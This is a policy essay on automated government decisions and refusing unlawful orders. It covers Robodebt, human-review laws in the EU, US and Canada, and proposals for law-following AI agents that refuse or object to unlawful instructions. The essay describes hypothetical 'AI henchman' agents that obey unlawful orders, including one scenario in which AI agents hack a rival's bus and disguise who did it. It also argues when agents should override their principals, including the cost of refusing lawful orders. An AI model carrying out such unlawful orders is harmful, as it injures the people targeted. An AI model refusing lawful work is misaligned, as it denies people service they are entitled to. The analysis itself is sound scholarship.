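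Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, objected after the scheme had started. In early 2016 she warned her supervisor and an internal help desk that staff had to ignore evidence that people owed nothing. She wrote that "we are being asked to commit a fraudulent act". A year later she emailed Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department. The Canberra Times reports that Taylor retired in mid-2017 after nobody heeded her warnings. She later testified to the royal commission and received a King's Birthday honour. After the commission's report, the public service stood Campbell down without pay and she then resigned, according to The Canberra Times' *Robodebt hero Colleen Taylor fears victims will be forgotten*.

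Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had also expressed concern about averaging in January 2015. But when the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the scheme in 2017, she left the 2014 legal advice out of her department's reply. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that she too had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It did not refer her or Withnell for prosecution, because a criminal court could not use what they had admitted to its investigators. The royal commission had referred six people, including Scott Morrison, who was social services minister when the scheme began and later became prime minister. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* notes that the anti-corruption commission made no finding of corruption against him.

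Mason and Kimber could judge the calculation early because it conflicted with the statute on paper. But they depended on other officials to tell them what the scheme would do, so a false description could defeat their objection. Taylor would have been much harder to mislead because she could see the evidence in people's files. By the time she objected, though, the department was trying to remove officers like her from most cases.

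Robodebt is weaker evidence that human officials would have stopped the scheme. In 2015 staff ran a manual version that already relied on the tax office's figures to raise a debt when someone did not respond. Automation mainly added scale, which did not require sophisticated software. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that the system consisted of rigid business rules.

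The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them. It also wanted Cabinet proposals to come with legal advice on whether they need legislation, and frontline staff to have better ways to report problems. Published rules would let outsiders judge a calculation that no caseworker performs. They might have helped with Robodebt, since the barrister Peter Hanks publicly argued in July 2017 that averaging was unlawful, but the scheme continued for more than two years afterwards. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms since then protect individual rights better but do little about the more powerful structural causes.

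### A more obedient executive branch

Robodebt automated one calculation, whereas Lawfare's agenda covers AI agents that could do much of a civil servant's job. The agenda expects such agents to follow the president and his appointees more reliably than people do, unless the law requires otherwise. It also expects fewer leaks, and warns that agents could act online without revealing that they belong to the government, which would make it hard to prove that the government was responsible.

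Speed also matters because courts can usually stop an unlawful policy only while it is in effect. The appointee's rule could suspend every affected payment overnight. Claimants could still sue, but recovering the missed payments months later would not restore a home they had already lost.

*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025), a lecture by a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, argues that AI will increase presidential power by strengthening emergency powers, law enforcement, government propaganda and secret national security operations. Most importantly for refusal, AI could let the president control how millions of officials make everyday decisions.

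He proposes training a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts. Agencies would send memos and recommendations through the model, which would check whether they matched the president's predicted preferences. White House staff would ask the president whether a sample of its decisions was right, and engineers would use his answers to correct the model. The president could then have an effective position on thousands of minor questions he had never considered.

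Rozenshtein's real example is DOGE, which he says used an AI model to classify federal employees' replies to a mass email offering deferred resignation. He was more cautious about a later email, telling Goldsmith in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that he did not know how far DOGE had got with analysing the replies. The example shows some interest in monitoring staff, but software that sorts employees' replies is very different from software that makes their decisions.

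The conversation took place before the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*. Rozenshtein expected the government to win, but argued that even with the power to dismiss agency heads, the president would still struggle to direct about three million civilian employees. They can delay instructions, misunderstand them, or never find out what the president wants. Rozenshtein saw this as a management problem, much of which AI could solve.

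The argument seems strongest for routine decisions. Rozenshtein accepts that a model would add little to a prominent military decision, because the president's close advisers already know his views. A model that scores asylum applications would be much easier to build, and an administration could adjust it until almost nobody qualified. If some of the rejected applicants were legally entitled to protection, the adjustment would be unlawful, but no asylum officer would have to reject anyone.

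### Friction and lawful policy

Goldsmith, a law professor, asked Rozenshtein why greater presidential control would necessarily be bad, since voters elect the president and not the bureaucracy. Officials who delay instructions can obstruct lawful policies as well as unlawful ones. Goldsmith argued that if AI systems obeyed the law, it would be wrong to call the result dictatorship.

Rozenshtein replied that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems follow the law reliably, and that Congress might be unable or unwilling to require it. He also thinks the public's wishes emerge from a balance between the president, Congress and the civil service. This point is more debatable, because it could justify officials in resisting a lawful policy that voters had chosen. But the case for refusing an unlawful order does not depend on it, because Congress is elected too and a president has no mandate to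 break its statutes.

Rozenshtein, Schneier and Sanders all see benefits in government AI, including faster service and smaller backlogs. A claimant who waits months for a disability decision is harmed by bureaucratic friction even if nobody intends it. The useful part of friction is therefore narrow. Agencies could reasonably automate routine work while keeping some way to stop an unlawful instruction, if that were technically possible.

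Better records might make up for some of the lost refusals. An appointee who has to enter an instruction under their own name, in a log they cannot alter, may be more careful than one who can telephone a caseworker. This would work best if an outside body held a copy of the log and could read it without the agency's permission. During Robodebt, for example, the department had the 2014 legal advice on file but did not include it when it first replied to the Ombudsman.

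The most serious objection is that this argument blames software for a failure of human institutions. An administration does not need AI to get round people who refuse. It can replace them with loyal staff or find a colleague willing to act, as happened when another Justice Department lawyer signed the motion to dismiss the case against New York's mayor. Many officials who worked on Robodebt went along with it and did not have to be replaced.

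Keeping a person in every process would not guarantee lawful government, because an administration can sometimes replace officials who refuse with loyal ones. But loyal replacements take time to find, can change their minds, and may later testify. Replacing one official who signs an order is also much easier than replacing the thousands who carry it out. AI would matter most for policies that would otherwise need more willing people than an administration could find.

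Goldsmith doubts that the American government is competent enough to build Rozenshtein's system in the next three to five years. Rozenshtein agrees that a complete version is unlikely by then, but thinks that even a 10 per cent increase in presidential power would matter. Robodebt partly supports him, since a badly designed system with simple rules still affected hundreds of thousands of people.

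### What Germany lets software decide

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows software to issue an administrative act without any human involvement only if a legal provision permits it and the decision leaves the authority neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An administrative act is a binding decision in an individual case, such as a permit or a demand for payment.

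The requirement of a legal provision might have hindered a scheme like Robodebt, whose supporters avoided asking Parliament for legislation. But the provision can be a regulation, which a minister with the necessary authority might make without a parliamentary vote. The provision also authorises only the use of software, so an unlawful calculation would remain unlawful.

Excluding discretionary decisions from automation leaves the weighing of competing interests to officials, but it offers much less protection against an unlawful rule. Averaging someone's income or counting how often a claimant has moved takes no discretion, so a fixed rule based on either is easy to automate, whether it is right or wrong.

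Social benefits fall under a separate provision, section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code. It permits full automation unless a case gives reason for an official to handle it, and requires the authority to consider relevant facts that the person has stated but the automated procedure would miss. A claimant who explained two moves could therefore insist that the agency consider the explanation. A claimant who did not know about the rule, or did not respond, would be less likely to benefit.

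Section 35a does not mention remonstration, and the duty to object in sections 36 and 63 continues to apply to officials who approve or maintain the software. The German caseworker who received a memo listing 40 claimants could object before stopping any payments. If software applies the same rule, an official can object when the agency adopts it. But if that official misses the problem or accepts a confirmed order, nobody receives a further order they could question when the system processes each of the 40 claimants.

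## Human review of automated decisions as a substitute

When software carries out an unlawful instruction, the person who gave it no longer needs a caseworker's cooperation in each case. Lawmakers have mostly responded by requiring human review, in which a person must check an automated system's decisions and be able to change them. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, observes that this is quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI in American government. He doubts its underlying assumption that accountability survives as long as somebody looks at the output.

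Suppose software suspends disability payments under the appointee's unlawful rule on claimants who move twice in a year, and an official has to review each suspension. The official's chance of stopping the plan depends on what they are allowed to check and what they are allowed to do about the problems they find. The main laws on human review differ on both points.

### The GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

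Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises. In the first two cases, the person can insist on human intervention and contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, as it usually will for a benefits agency, the article requires only "suitable measures" to protect the person. According to a recital, one of the regulation's explanatory notes, these should include human intervention.

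An agency could evade a rule on "solely" automated decisions by paying a clerk to approve whatever the software produces. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. According to the National Law Review, the court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports that the court noted banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was poor, so it did not matter that bank staff were involved. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* says the court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

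The ruling concerned a score that one organisation passed to another, so it does not directly settle the position of an agency whose own staff approve its software's output. But the reasoning seems to apply there too. If the staff follow the software almost every time, a court could well find that the software made the decision. European data protection authorities take a similar view in their guidance, which requires the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

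If nobody reviews a decision and no exception applies, the decision is unlawful. The person affected can complain to a data protection authority or go to court, but first has to find out that software made the decision.

### The AI Act's postponed duties

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26 requires an organisation using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These people must be able to understand the system's limits and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output in any particular case, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar control.

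Pressing the stop button is the closest thing in any of these laws to refusing an order, but Article 14 mainly requires that the button exist. An agency could reserve it for technical emergencies and still claim to comply. A reviewer could argue, however, that authority to oversee a system must include authority to stop it when its decisions are unlawful.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported that an amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists access to essential services among the areas these systems cover, so the new date should apply to software that decides on benefits. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

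Older systems may remain exempt for longer. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a stand-alone system already on the market in December 2027 comes under the duties only if someone substantially modifies it later. Public authorities have a separate rule, and the original Act gave them until August 2030 to make their older systems comply.

The Act may not apply to the appointee's rule. Its recitals exclude software that only executes rules written by people, and counting changes of address is such a rule.

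### The American memorandum

In the United States, the main requirement comes from a 2025 memorandum by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, usually known as M-25-21. It replaced a memorandum from the Biden administration. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both documents to the same decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics.

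The memorandum sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as civil rights or access to government services. Agencies must ensure human oversight "suitable" for the use. They must also give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". The memorandum does not specify who should carry out the review or whether that person can override the system.

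Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they followed these practices, and must stop using any high-impact AI that does not comply. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase the overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, renew it every year and publish a summary. Pilot programmes of limited scale and duration are exempt.

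This arrangement gives the claimants little protection if the unlawful instruction comes from the agency's leadership or the President, because the chief AI officer works for the agency and OMB is part of the President's office. The memorandum also states that it creates no rights for the public, so a claimant cannot sue on the ground that nobody reviewed the suspension. The Regulatory Review's *Challenges of the Chainsaw Approach to Public Sector Automation* predicted that the administration would be more inclined to waive the requirements when they were inconvenient, and that agencies would struggle to oversee AI after losing many experienced staff. The Federation of American Scientists expects smaller agencies to have the most trouble, including some whose tools matter most to people on low incomes.

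M-25-21 also excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules", so, like the AI Act, it would not cover the two-moves rule or a scheme like Robodebt. Software that reliably applies an unlawful rule can do just as much harm as a machine that behaves unpredictably, though the exclusion makes sense if unpredictability is the main danger.

### Canada's directive

Canada avoids this gap. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive covers any system that replaces or assists an official's judgment, including one that follows fixed rules. The directive excludes systems that only apply simple criteria set by law, such as a minimum age of 18. The two-moves rule appears in no statute, so the directive should cover it, but a department that wrongly believed the rule had a legal basis might conclude that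 the directive did not apply.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts systems into four levels by likely impact. The version before a June 2025 amendment allowed software to decide alone at levels I and II, where the effects are likely to be reversible, but required a human to make the final decision at levels III and IV. Level III systems needed approval from the deputy head, who is the department's most senior official, and level IV systems needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

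The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed keeping the human decision at levels III and IV and letting people override the software at the lower levels too. It also proposed requiring departments to record overrides and use them to find and correct problems. The government's *Progress on AI in government* describes the amendment adopted on 24 June 2025 more generally, as improving transparency, senior officials' accountability, testing and monitoring.

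The senior official responsible for the programme completes the assessment that determines the system's level. That official could argue that a suspended payment is only a short-term loss because the department can restore it later, although a claimant who could not pay the rent in the meantime would probably disagree. Classifying the loss as short-term would put the system at level II, where nobody has to review individual suspensions before they take effect.

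| | Who reviews | When | Power to override | If nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Someone acting for the organisation responsible | Before the decision, or afterwards if an exception applies | Must be able to change the decision | The decision is unlawful unless an exception applies |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Trained people assigned by the organisation using the system | While the system is in use, from December 2027 at the earliest | Can reverse an output and interrupt the system | Regulators can act, but each member state decides how far to fine its public authorities |
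| M-25-21 (US) | The agency chooses | After the decision, "when appropriate" | Not specified | The agency must stop using the AI unless it has a waiver |
| Canada's directive, levels III and IV | The official who makes the final decision | Before the decision | Complete, because the official decides | The Treasury Board chooses the consequences for the department |

### Checking the case instead of the rule

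Even a conscientious reviewer may find nothing wrong with the suspensions. The first file shows that the claimant moved in March and again in September, and the agency's instructions require a suspension after two moves. If the reviewer's task is to check that the software applied the instructions properly, there is no error to report in this file or any of the others.

A caseworker who refuses the appointee's order rejects the instruction behind all the suspensions, while a reviewer normally takes that instruction as given and checks one case at a time. Review is therefore good at finding mistakes that vary from file to file, such as a mistyped address or two people with the same name, but poor at finding an unlawful rule, because the rule affects every file the same way and the results look normal.

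A reviewer could compare the suspensions with the statute instead, but few agencies would ask a junior official with hundreds of files to do this. An official who did it unasked would be questioning the order, much as an official who refuses it does. When claimants appeal to a court, the judge routinely compares the agency's rule with the statute. The standard the reviewer applies may therefore matter more than whether the reviewer is human.

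Some of the laws provide for a check on the rule itself. Canadian departments must consult their lawyers when they first plan an automated system. M-25-21 requires an impact assessment, comments from a reviewer who did not help to develop the AI, and the signature of the person who accepts the risk. The signature resembles a certifying officer's, but the signer owes no money if the system turns out to be unlawful. These checks happen early enough for one objection to prevent thousands of decisions, but they depend on an honest description of what the system will do.

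### A simple model of review

The number of unlawful decisions that reviewers stop is roughly:

decisions × unlawful share × share reviewed × chance of detection × chance that the reviewer acts

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose the software makes 10,000 decisions, of which 2 per cent (200) are unlawful. Officials review all 10,000, detect 30 per cent of the unlawful ones and act on half of those they detect. They stop 10,000 × 0.02 × 1 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 30 unlawful decisions, and the other 170 take effect.

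If only the chance of detection changes, the result changes in proportion:

| Chance of detection | Unlawful decisions stopped, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| 60% | 60 |
| 30% | 30 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 1% | 1 |

The bottom row is probably closest to the case where all 200 unlawful decisions follow from one unlawful rule that reviewers have to apply. If one official could have prevented all 200 by refusing to implement that rule, even a refusal with only a 1 per cent chance of succeeding would have stopped two decisions on average, twice as many as the review. Review works better than refusal for scattered mistakes, because a reviewer has a new chance of finding a mistake in each file and there is no single order to refuse.

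The model excludes reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers also misjudge 2 per cent of the 9,800 lawful decisions and act on half of those misjudgments, they will wrongly change 98 lawful decisions while stopping 30 unlawful ones. That may be acceptable if a mistake means a payment continues a little longer, but an agency could reasonably hesitate to accept it if a mistake means releasing a dangerous prisoner.

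The factors also affect each other. At five minutes a file, reviewing 10,000 decisions takes about 830 hours, or half a year's work for one person. At 30 minutes a file, the same hours would cover only about one file in six. Even if the reviewers then detected every unlawful decision they saw, they would stop about 17, fewer than before, unless the agency could select the most suspicious files.

### How reviewers behave

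*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that officials may depart from the software's output, and some require human involvement to be meaningful. Green found that they all rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He concluded from research on human judgment that people mostly cannot, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look legitimate without fixing them. Green reviewed policies and earlier studies but did not test reviewers himself, so his conclusion depends on the quality of that research.

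In an early example from practice, Polish employment offices used software from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the profile but did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to official figures publicised by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. The clerks reportedly lacked time, feared trouble with their superiors and thought the software was objective.

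That low rate suggests that clerks merely rubber-stamped the results, and it is often cited as proof, but it could also mean that the software was usually right. In the illustrative model, reviewers stop 30 decisions out of 10,000, an override rate of 0.3 per cent, although 2 per cent of the decisions are unlawful. The rate would be the same if only 0.3 per cent were unlawful and the reviewers caught every one. Telling these situations apart requires an independent check of the cases that reviewers approved.

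*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports mixed results from three experiments on deference to algorithms in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with evidence that should have made them doubt it. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second experiment, with 904 participants, people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group, whatever its source. The civil servants did not do this, perhaps because a scandal over discriminatory childcare benefit investigations had recently made them more careful.

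These results suggest that officials do not defer to computers more than to human experts. They are less reassuring about unlawful orders, because an official who defers equally to an expert and an algorithm may defer to any source the agency presents as authoritative.

Reviewers did better at a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software gave each report a risk score and a technical fault made some scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override the score. The staff had their own information from the caller and official records, so they could judge the family's risk without relying on the score.

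*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in 2025, reports an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They followed advice from a discriminatory system as often as advice from a fair one. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

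The difference between the last two studies fits the distinction between faulty cases and faulty rules. In Allegheny County, the fault produced odd scores for particular families, which experienced staff could recognise. In the Commission's experiment, the problem lay in how the system treated a whole group, so each recommendation could look reasonable on its own. An unlawful benefits rule is more like the second problem, but this is only an analogy, because the experiment's participants worked for private employers and none of these studies asked officials to apply a rule that plainly contradicted a statute.

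Most of this research also predates AI systems that write a fluent explanation for each decision. Such an explanation might help a reviewer notice that the reasoning has no basis in the statute, or it might make an unlawful decision more convincing.

### Making reviewers more like refusers

The most useful change would be to let a reviewer halt the system when a problem appears to affect many cases. In the illustrative model, reviewers detect 60 unlawful decisions. If each detection has a 5 per cent chance of leading someone to recognise the common cause and halt the system, the chance that somebody does so is 95 per cent. If reviewers detect only two because they take the rule as given, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. Authority to halt the system is therefore much more useful when reviewers can also see the statute and the instructions behind the software.

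A halt also delays lawful decisions, but the agency can reduce the harm by choosing carefully what happens in the meantime. If reviewers halt the suspensions and the payments continue, claimants lose nothing while lawyers examine the rule. Senior officials could be allowed to restart the system, but only through a written order that gives their reasons. This would identify who made the decision, as German remonstration does.

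Reviewers also need enough time to form their own opinion. A reviewer expected to check 100 files in an eight-hour day has under five minutes for each. A reviewer who sees only the software's conclusion has nothing to compare it with. The Allegheny staff could catch wrong scores because they had other information about the family and had to consider it anyway.

Many agencies would ask for reasons only when a reviewer disagrees with the software, which makes agreeing easier, especially late in the day. Requiring a short reason for agreement too, citing the provision that allows the suspension, would make the two choices take similar effort. A reviewer who looked for a provision allowing suspension because someone had moved twice would find none. Some reviewers would probably paste in the same sentence every time, so requiring full reasons for a random sample of decisions might work better.

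Publishing override rates would let outsiders notice when reviewers agree with every automated decision, or when one office overrides far more often than another. Canada's 2024 draft would have required departments to record overrides and act on what they learned, and those records would be a good basis for published rates. But managers might treat a published rate as a target and press reviewers to keep it low. Agencies could guard against this by adding test cases with known errors to the files and publishing how many the reviewers caught. This would also directly measure how likely reviewers are to catch an error, which override rates cannot do.

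None of this will help if reviewers expect punishment for using their powers. The Polish clerks' fear of their superiors would be rational in many agencies. The American right to refuse protects an employee who refuses an order to approve unlawful suspensions, but a reviewer who overrides many cases may not have disobeyed any order. A manager could give that reviewer a poor appraisal for working slowly, and the reviewer would have to argue that the written overrides were protected disclosures. In Europe, the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act, but an unlawful benefits rule does not necessarily breach it. A statute could close both gaps by forbidding managers to punish good-faith overrides.

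Agencies would also need people at other points in the process. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), which draws on a workshop of advocates, officials and technical experts, describes "encircling" public benefits AI with human oversight. When software applies an unlawful rule, the person who approves the software matters more than the person who checks its output.

### Whether review is worth having

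Review can help even if it stops few unlawful decisions. In the model, 30 claimants keep their payments because of it. It also gives people someone to explain their circumstances to, and it keeps officials in contact with the files, which is how Colleen Taylor noticed the problem with Robodebt.

Human review can also restore the older protections. If the law requires an official to make the final decision, as Canada's directive does at the higher levels, the appointee needs that official to approve the suspensions. An instruction to approve them is an order, which the official can object to or refuse under whatever rules apply. Officials therefore have more opportunity to refuse when software only recommends a suspension than when it suspends payments and someone reviews the suspension afterwards.

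Critics answer that review mostly protects the people who chose the system. An essay about technology companies in Tech Policy Press argues that review passes the burden to scattered reviewers with little power, so that harms are "mitigated, but never halted". Elish (2019) calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because the nearest human absorbs the blame for a system they barely control, much as part of a car absorbs the force of a collision. In the disability example, the reviewer's name would appear on every suspension, while the appointee's might appear only on a change request that the claimants never see. The appointee could also truthfully assure a court or a committee that an official had checked each case.

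The critics seem right about the kind of review agencies are likely to adopt, in which reviewers have short deadlines, apply the agency's own rule and cannot halt anything. Such review may be worse than none, because legislators may see it as a check and decide they need no other. The critics' argument is weaker against a reviewer who decides before the payment stops, can consult the statute and cannot be punished for disagreeing. But employing such reviewers would use up much of the money that automation was supposed to save, so an agency that automated to cut staff has little reason to hire them unless the law requires it.

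Green would move most of the effort to the stage before an agency adopts an algorithm. The agency would have to justify using one at all, show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works, and win democratic approval. This would guard against an unlawful rule much better than checking files, because the public could object to the rule before it affected anyone. It would work less well if the agency changed the rule after approval, as the appointee could by changing a single setting. The approval would have to cover later changes too, and someone inside the agency would still have to be willing to report an unapproved change.

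## Software designed to refuse unlawful orders

Another option besides human review is to design the software itself to refuse unlawful orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer much as an employee would. A law-following agent is loyal to its principal, the person or body it works for, but refuses to break the law for them. An "AI henchman" is just as loyal but will break the law whenever that serves the principal.

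Suppose the benefits agency replaces its caseworkers with agents that run on a language model, and the appointee tells them to suspend payments to everyone who has moved twice in a year. The agents can compare this instruction with the disability statute. A henchman agent would suspend the payments unless the appointee seemed likely to get into trouble. A law-following agent would refuse if its designers had included the statute among the laws it must follow and it read the statute correctly.

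### From loyal agents to lawful ones

An AI henchman does not break the law at every opportunity. O'Keefe and colleagues compare it to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit because a traffic stop might expose the drugs. If the law holds principals liable for what their agents do, henchmen will avoid many offences.

The threat of lawsuits is a weak deterrent in government, where immunity rules block many of them. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a warden who punishes a prisoner by forging a doctor's note to stop his medicine. Missing the medicine permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. He can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay. If an AI agent running the prison forges the note instead, the prisoner cannot sue it because it is not a person. The state may be immune, and the medical staff did not know the note was false.

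Some laws are meant to ensure that the people who act for a government will obey the law. They include the rules on refusing unlawful orders and those that generally bar convicted felons from the FBI and the armed forces. O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that software with similar powers should meet a similar standard before a government may use it.

*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) takes its main example from a Supreme Court dissent. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Court held that presidents are immune from prosecution for acts within their exclusive constitutional authority. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, imagined a president ordering SEAL Team Six, a Navy special operations unit, to assassinate a political rival. The paper points out that the unit's members would have a legal duty to refuse even if the president were immune.

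The longer article moves the order to 2032 and gives it to "Cyber SEAL Team Six", a group of AI agents. The agents learn that the rival's self-driving campaign bus will cross a bridge in Michigan, so they hack the bus and steer it into the water. They imitate the coding style of foreign hackers to hide who did it.

The example shows why a subordinate's refusal matters more when nobody can prosecute the person who gave the order. It is less useful for deciding how to design an agent, because an order to murder a candidate is manifestly unlawful. A reader of O'Keefe's earlier series, *Law-Following AI 1*, objected that an AI system that follows human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway. The objection fails for the henchman, which follows the preferences of the president who wants the murder, but it is a fair reminder that the proposal has to work for less obvious orders. O'Keefe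 and Ramakrishnan give an example in which tax agents quietly choose the president's opponents for audits and leave no record of a decision to do so.

A president could also divide the order among several agents, so that one might look up the bus's route while another searches its software for weaknesses. Neither task is plainly unlawful on its own. The officials who objected to Robodebt had the same difficulty when colleagues misdescribed the scheme to them.

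### Which laws the agent follows

The law currently places duties on people and organisations, so software cannot, strictly speaking, break it. O'Keefe and colleagues propose making AI agents "legal actors", with duties but no rights. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) finds an existing analogue in Spanish law.

O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that agents should follow every law. They give priority to the central parts of constitutional and criminal law and to basic tort law, which covers wrongs such as negligence. An agent that followed only those laws would refuse to take part in the murder, but it might still obey the appointee, because the two-moves rule breaks a benefits statute, which may be neither a crime nor a constitutional violation. German officials have to carry out some confirmed orders for much the same reason. An agent that works for a government should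 therefore also follow the statutes its agency administers, which are far fewer than all the laws.

Even then, the agency could argue that the statute binds it and not its software, much as in Standley's case. The British judgment on the Rwanda policy suggests a better rule, under which the legal limits on a minister also bind anyone who acts in the minister's name. Congress could require software agents to refuse any act that would be unlawful for the agency.

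### How sure the agent must be

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that an agent may sometimes have to take an action that could turn out to be illegal. The right level of risk depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. If *p* is the probability that an order is unlawful, *U* the harm from carrying out an unlawful order and *R* the harm from refusing a lawful one, the agent should refuse when:

*p* × *U* > (1 − *p*) × *R*, or equivalently *p* > *R* / (*U* + *R*)

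If wrongly stopping a disability payment does nine times as much harm as wrongly continuing it, the agent should refuse to stop a payment when the chance that stopping it is unlawful exceeds 10 per cent. If wrongly refusing an order does nine times as much harm as wrongly obeying it, as might be true of an order to intercept a missile, the threshold rises to 90 per cent. A single threshold for the whole government would therefore be a mistake. Somebody also has to choose values for the harm of wrongly obeying (*U*) and of wrongly refusing (*R*), and an agency that wanted obedient software could set *R* very high.

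### Refusing, objecting and reporting

An agent that is unsure whether an order is lawful could object instead of refusing, as German and EU officials do. It would name the law it expected the order to break, then wait. If a second official confirmed the order in writing, the agent would comply unless the act was a crime.

| Instruction | Agent that refuses | Agent that objects and asks for confirmation |
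|---|---|---|
| Kill a political rival | Refuses | Refuses, because the act is a crime |
| Suspend payments after two moves | Refuses, if the benefits statute is on its list | Suspends them once a second official signs |
| Pay a programme that the law bars by name | Refuses | Pays once a second official signs, unless the payment would be a crime |
| Pay a grantee whose payment is lawful but looks doubtful | May block the payment | Pays after a short delay |

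Objecting is clearly better in the last row. In the second and third rows, the agent's objection stops only a superior who is careless or does not want to sign. It is also weaker than a caseworker's objection, because once the confirmation arrives, the agent will not resign, talk to a colleague or hesitate.

The best design would probably have the agent refuse when an order was plainly illegal and object when its legality was doubtful, like the EU's rule for its own staff. After an objection, confirmation should come from a named career official, not from the appointee or other software. That official could refuse to confirm an unlawful suspension, and section 2302 would protect the refusal if confirming the suspension would itself break the law. The agent's objection would also show which statute was at stake, which the engineers and reviewers in earlier examples often did not know.

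Reporting could supplement either design. Lawfare's agenda covers automatic reports of wrongdoing, real-time updates to designated congressional committees, and automatic compliance with subpoenas and court orders. A report does not stop the act, and a committee that received frequent false alarms would learn to ignore them. But a report of every confirmed objection would be short, and it would disclose the software's objections much as the publication of ministerial directions discloses those of British civil servants.

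### Whose reading of the law counts

O'Keefe and colleagues worry that an AI agent relying on its own analysis of the law might reach radically unorthodox conclusions, and that acting on them could threaten the stability of the legal order. They find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule. The prediction would have to exclude improper influences, so the agent could not treat an act as lawful because it expected to hide the evidence or obtain a pardon. American federal courts already do something similar when they predict how a state's highest court would decide a point of state law.

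This method fails where courts are unlikely to rule, as is the case for many of the laws that bind the executive branch. The usual authority on those laws is the Office of Legal Counsel, which is part of the same branch that gives the orders. Lawfare's agenda lists the growing use of the office's opinions to shield legally doubtful acts as one of the current strains on the constitutional system.

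If the Office's opinions bound every agent, one memorandum could make thousands of agents carry out an order that all of them would otherwise have refused. Human officials, such as certifying officers, can at least doubt such an opinion. But if the opinions did not bind the agents, a company's software would in effect overrule the President's lawyers. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan leave open whether requiring the use of law-following agents would intrude on the President's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. They think there are good arguments that it would not, but note the present Supreme Court's sympathy for broad claims of executive power.

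As a compromise, Congress could rank the sources. Court rulings and clear statutory text would come first, and an opinion from the Office would settle only questions that they left open. Only opinions that Congress could read would count. The Office could still stretch a vague statute, but it could not authorise a payment that a statute bars by name.

### What suppliers ask of their models

AI companies publish rules for how their models should behave. O'Keefe and colleagues quote two early versions. OpenAI's Model Spec of February 2025 required its models to comply with applicable laws and not to take illegal actions directly. Anthropic's 2023 constitution for its model Claude favoured the response least associated with "illegal, fraudulent, or manipulative activity". Neither passage settles what a model should do when a government insists that its order is lawful, and the companies can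 rewrite their rules at any time.

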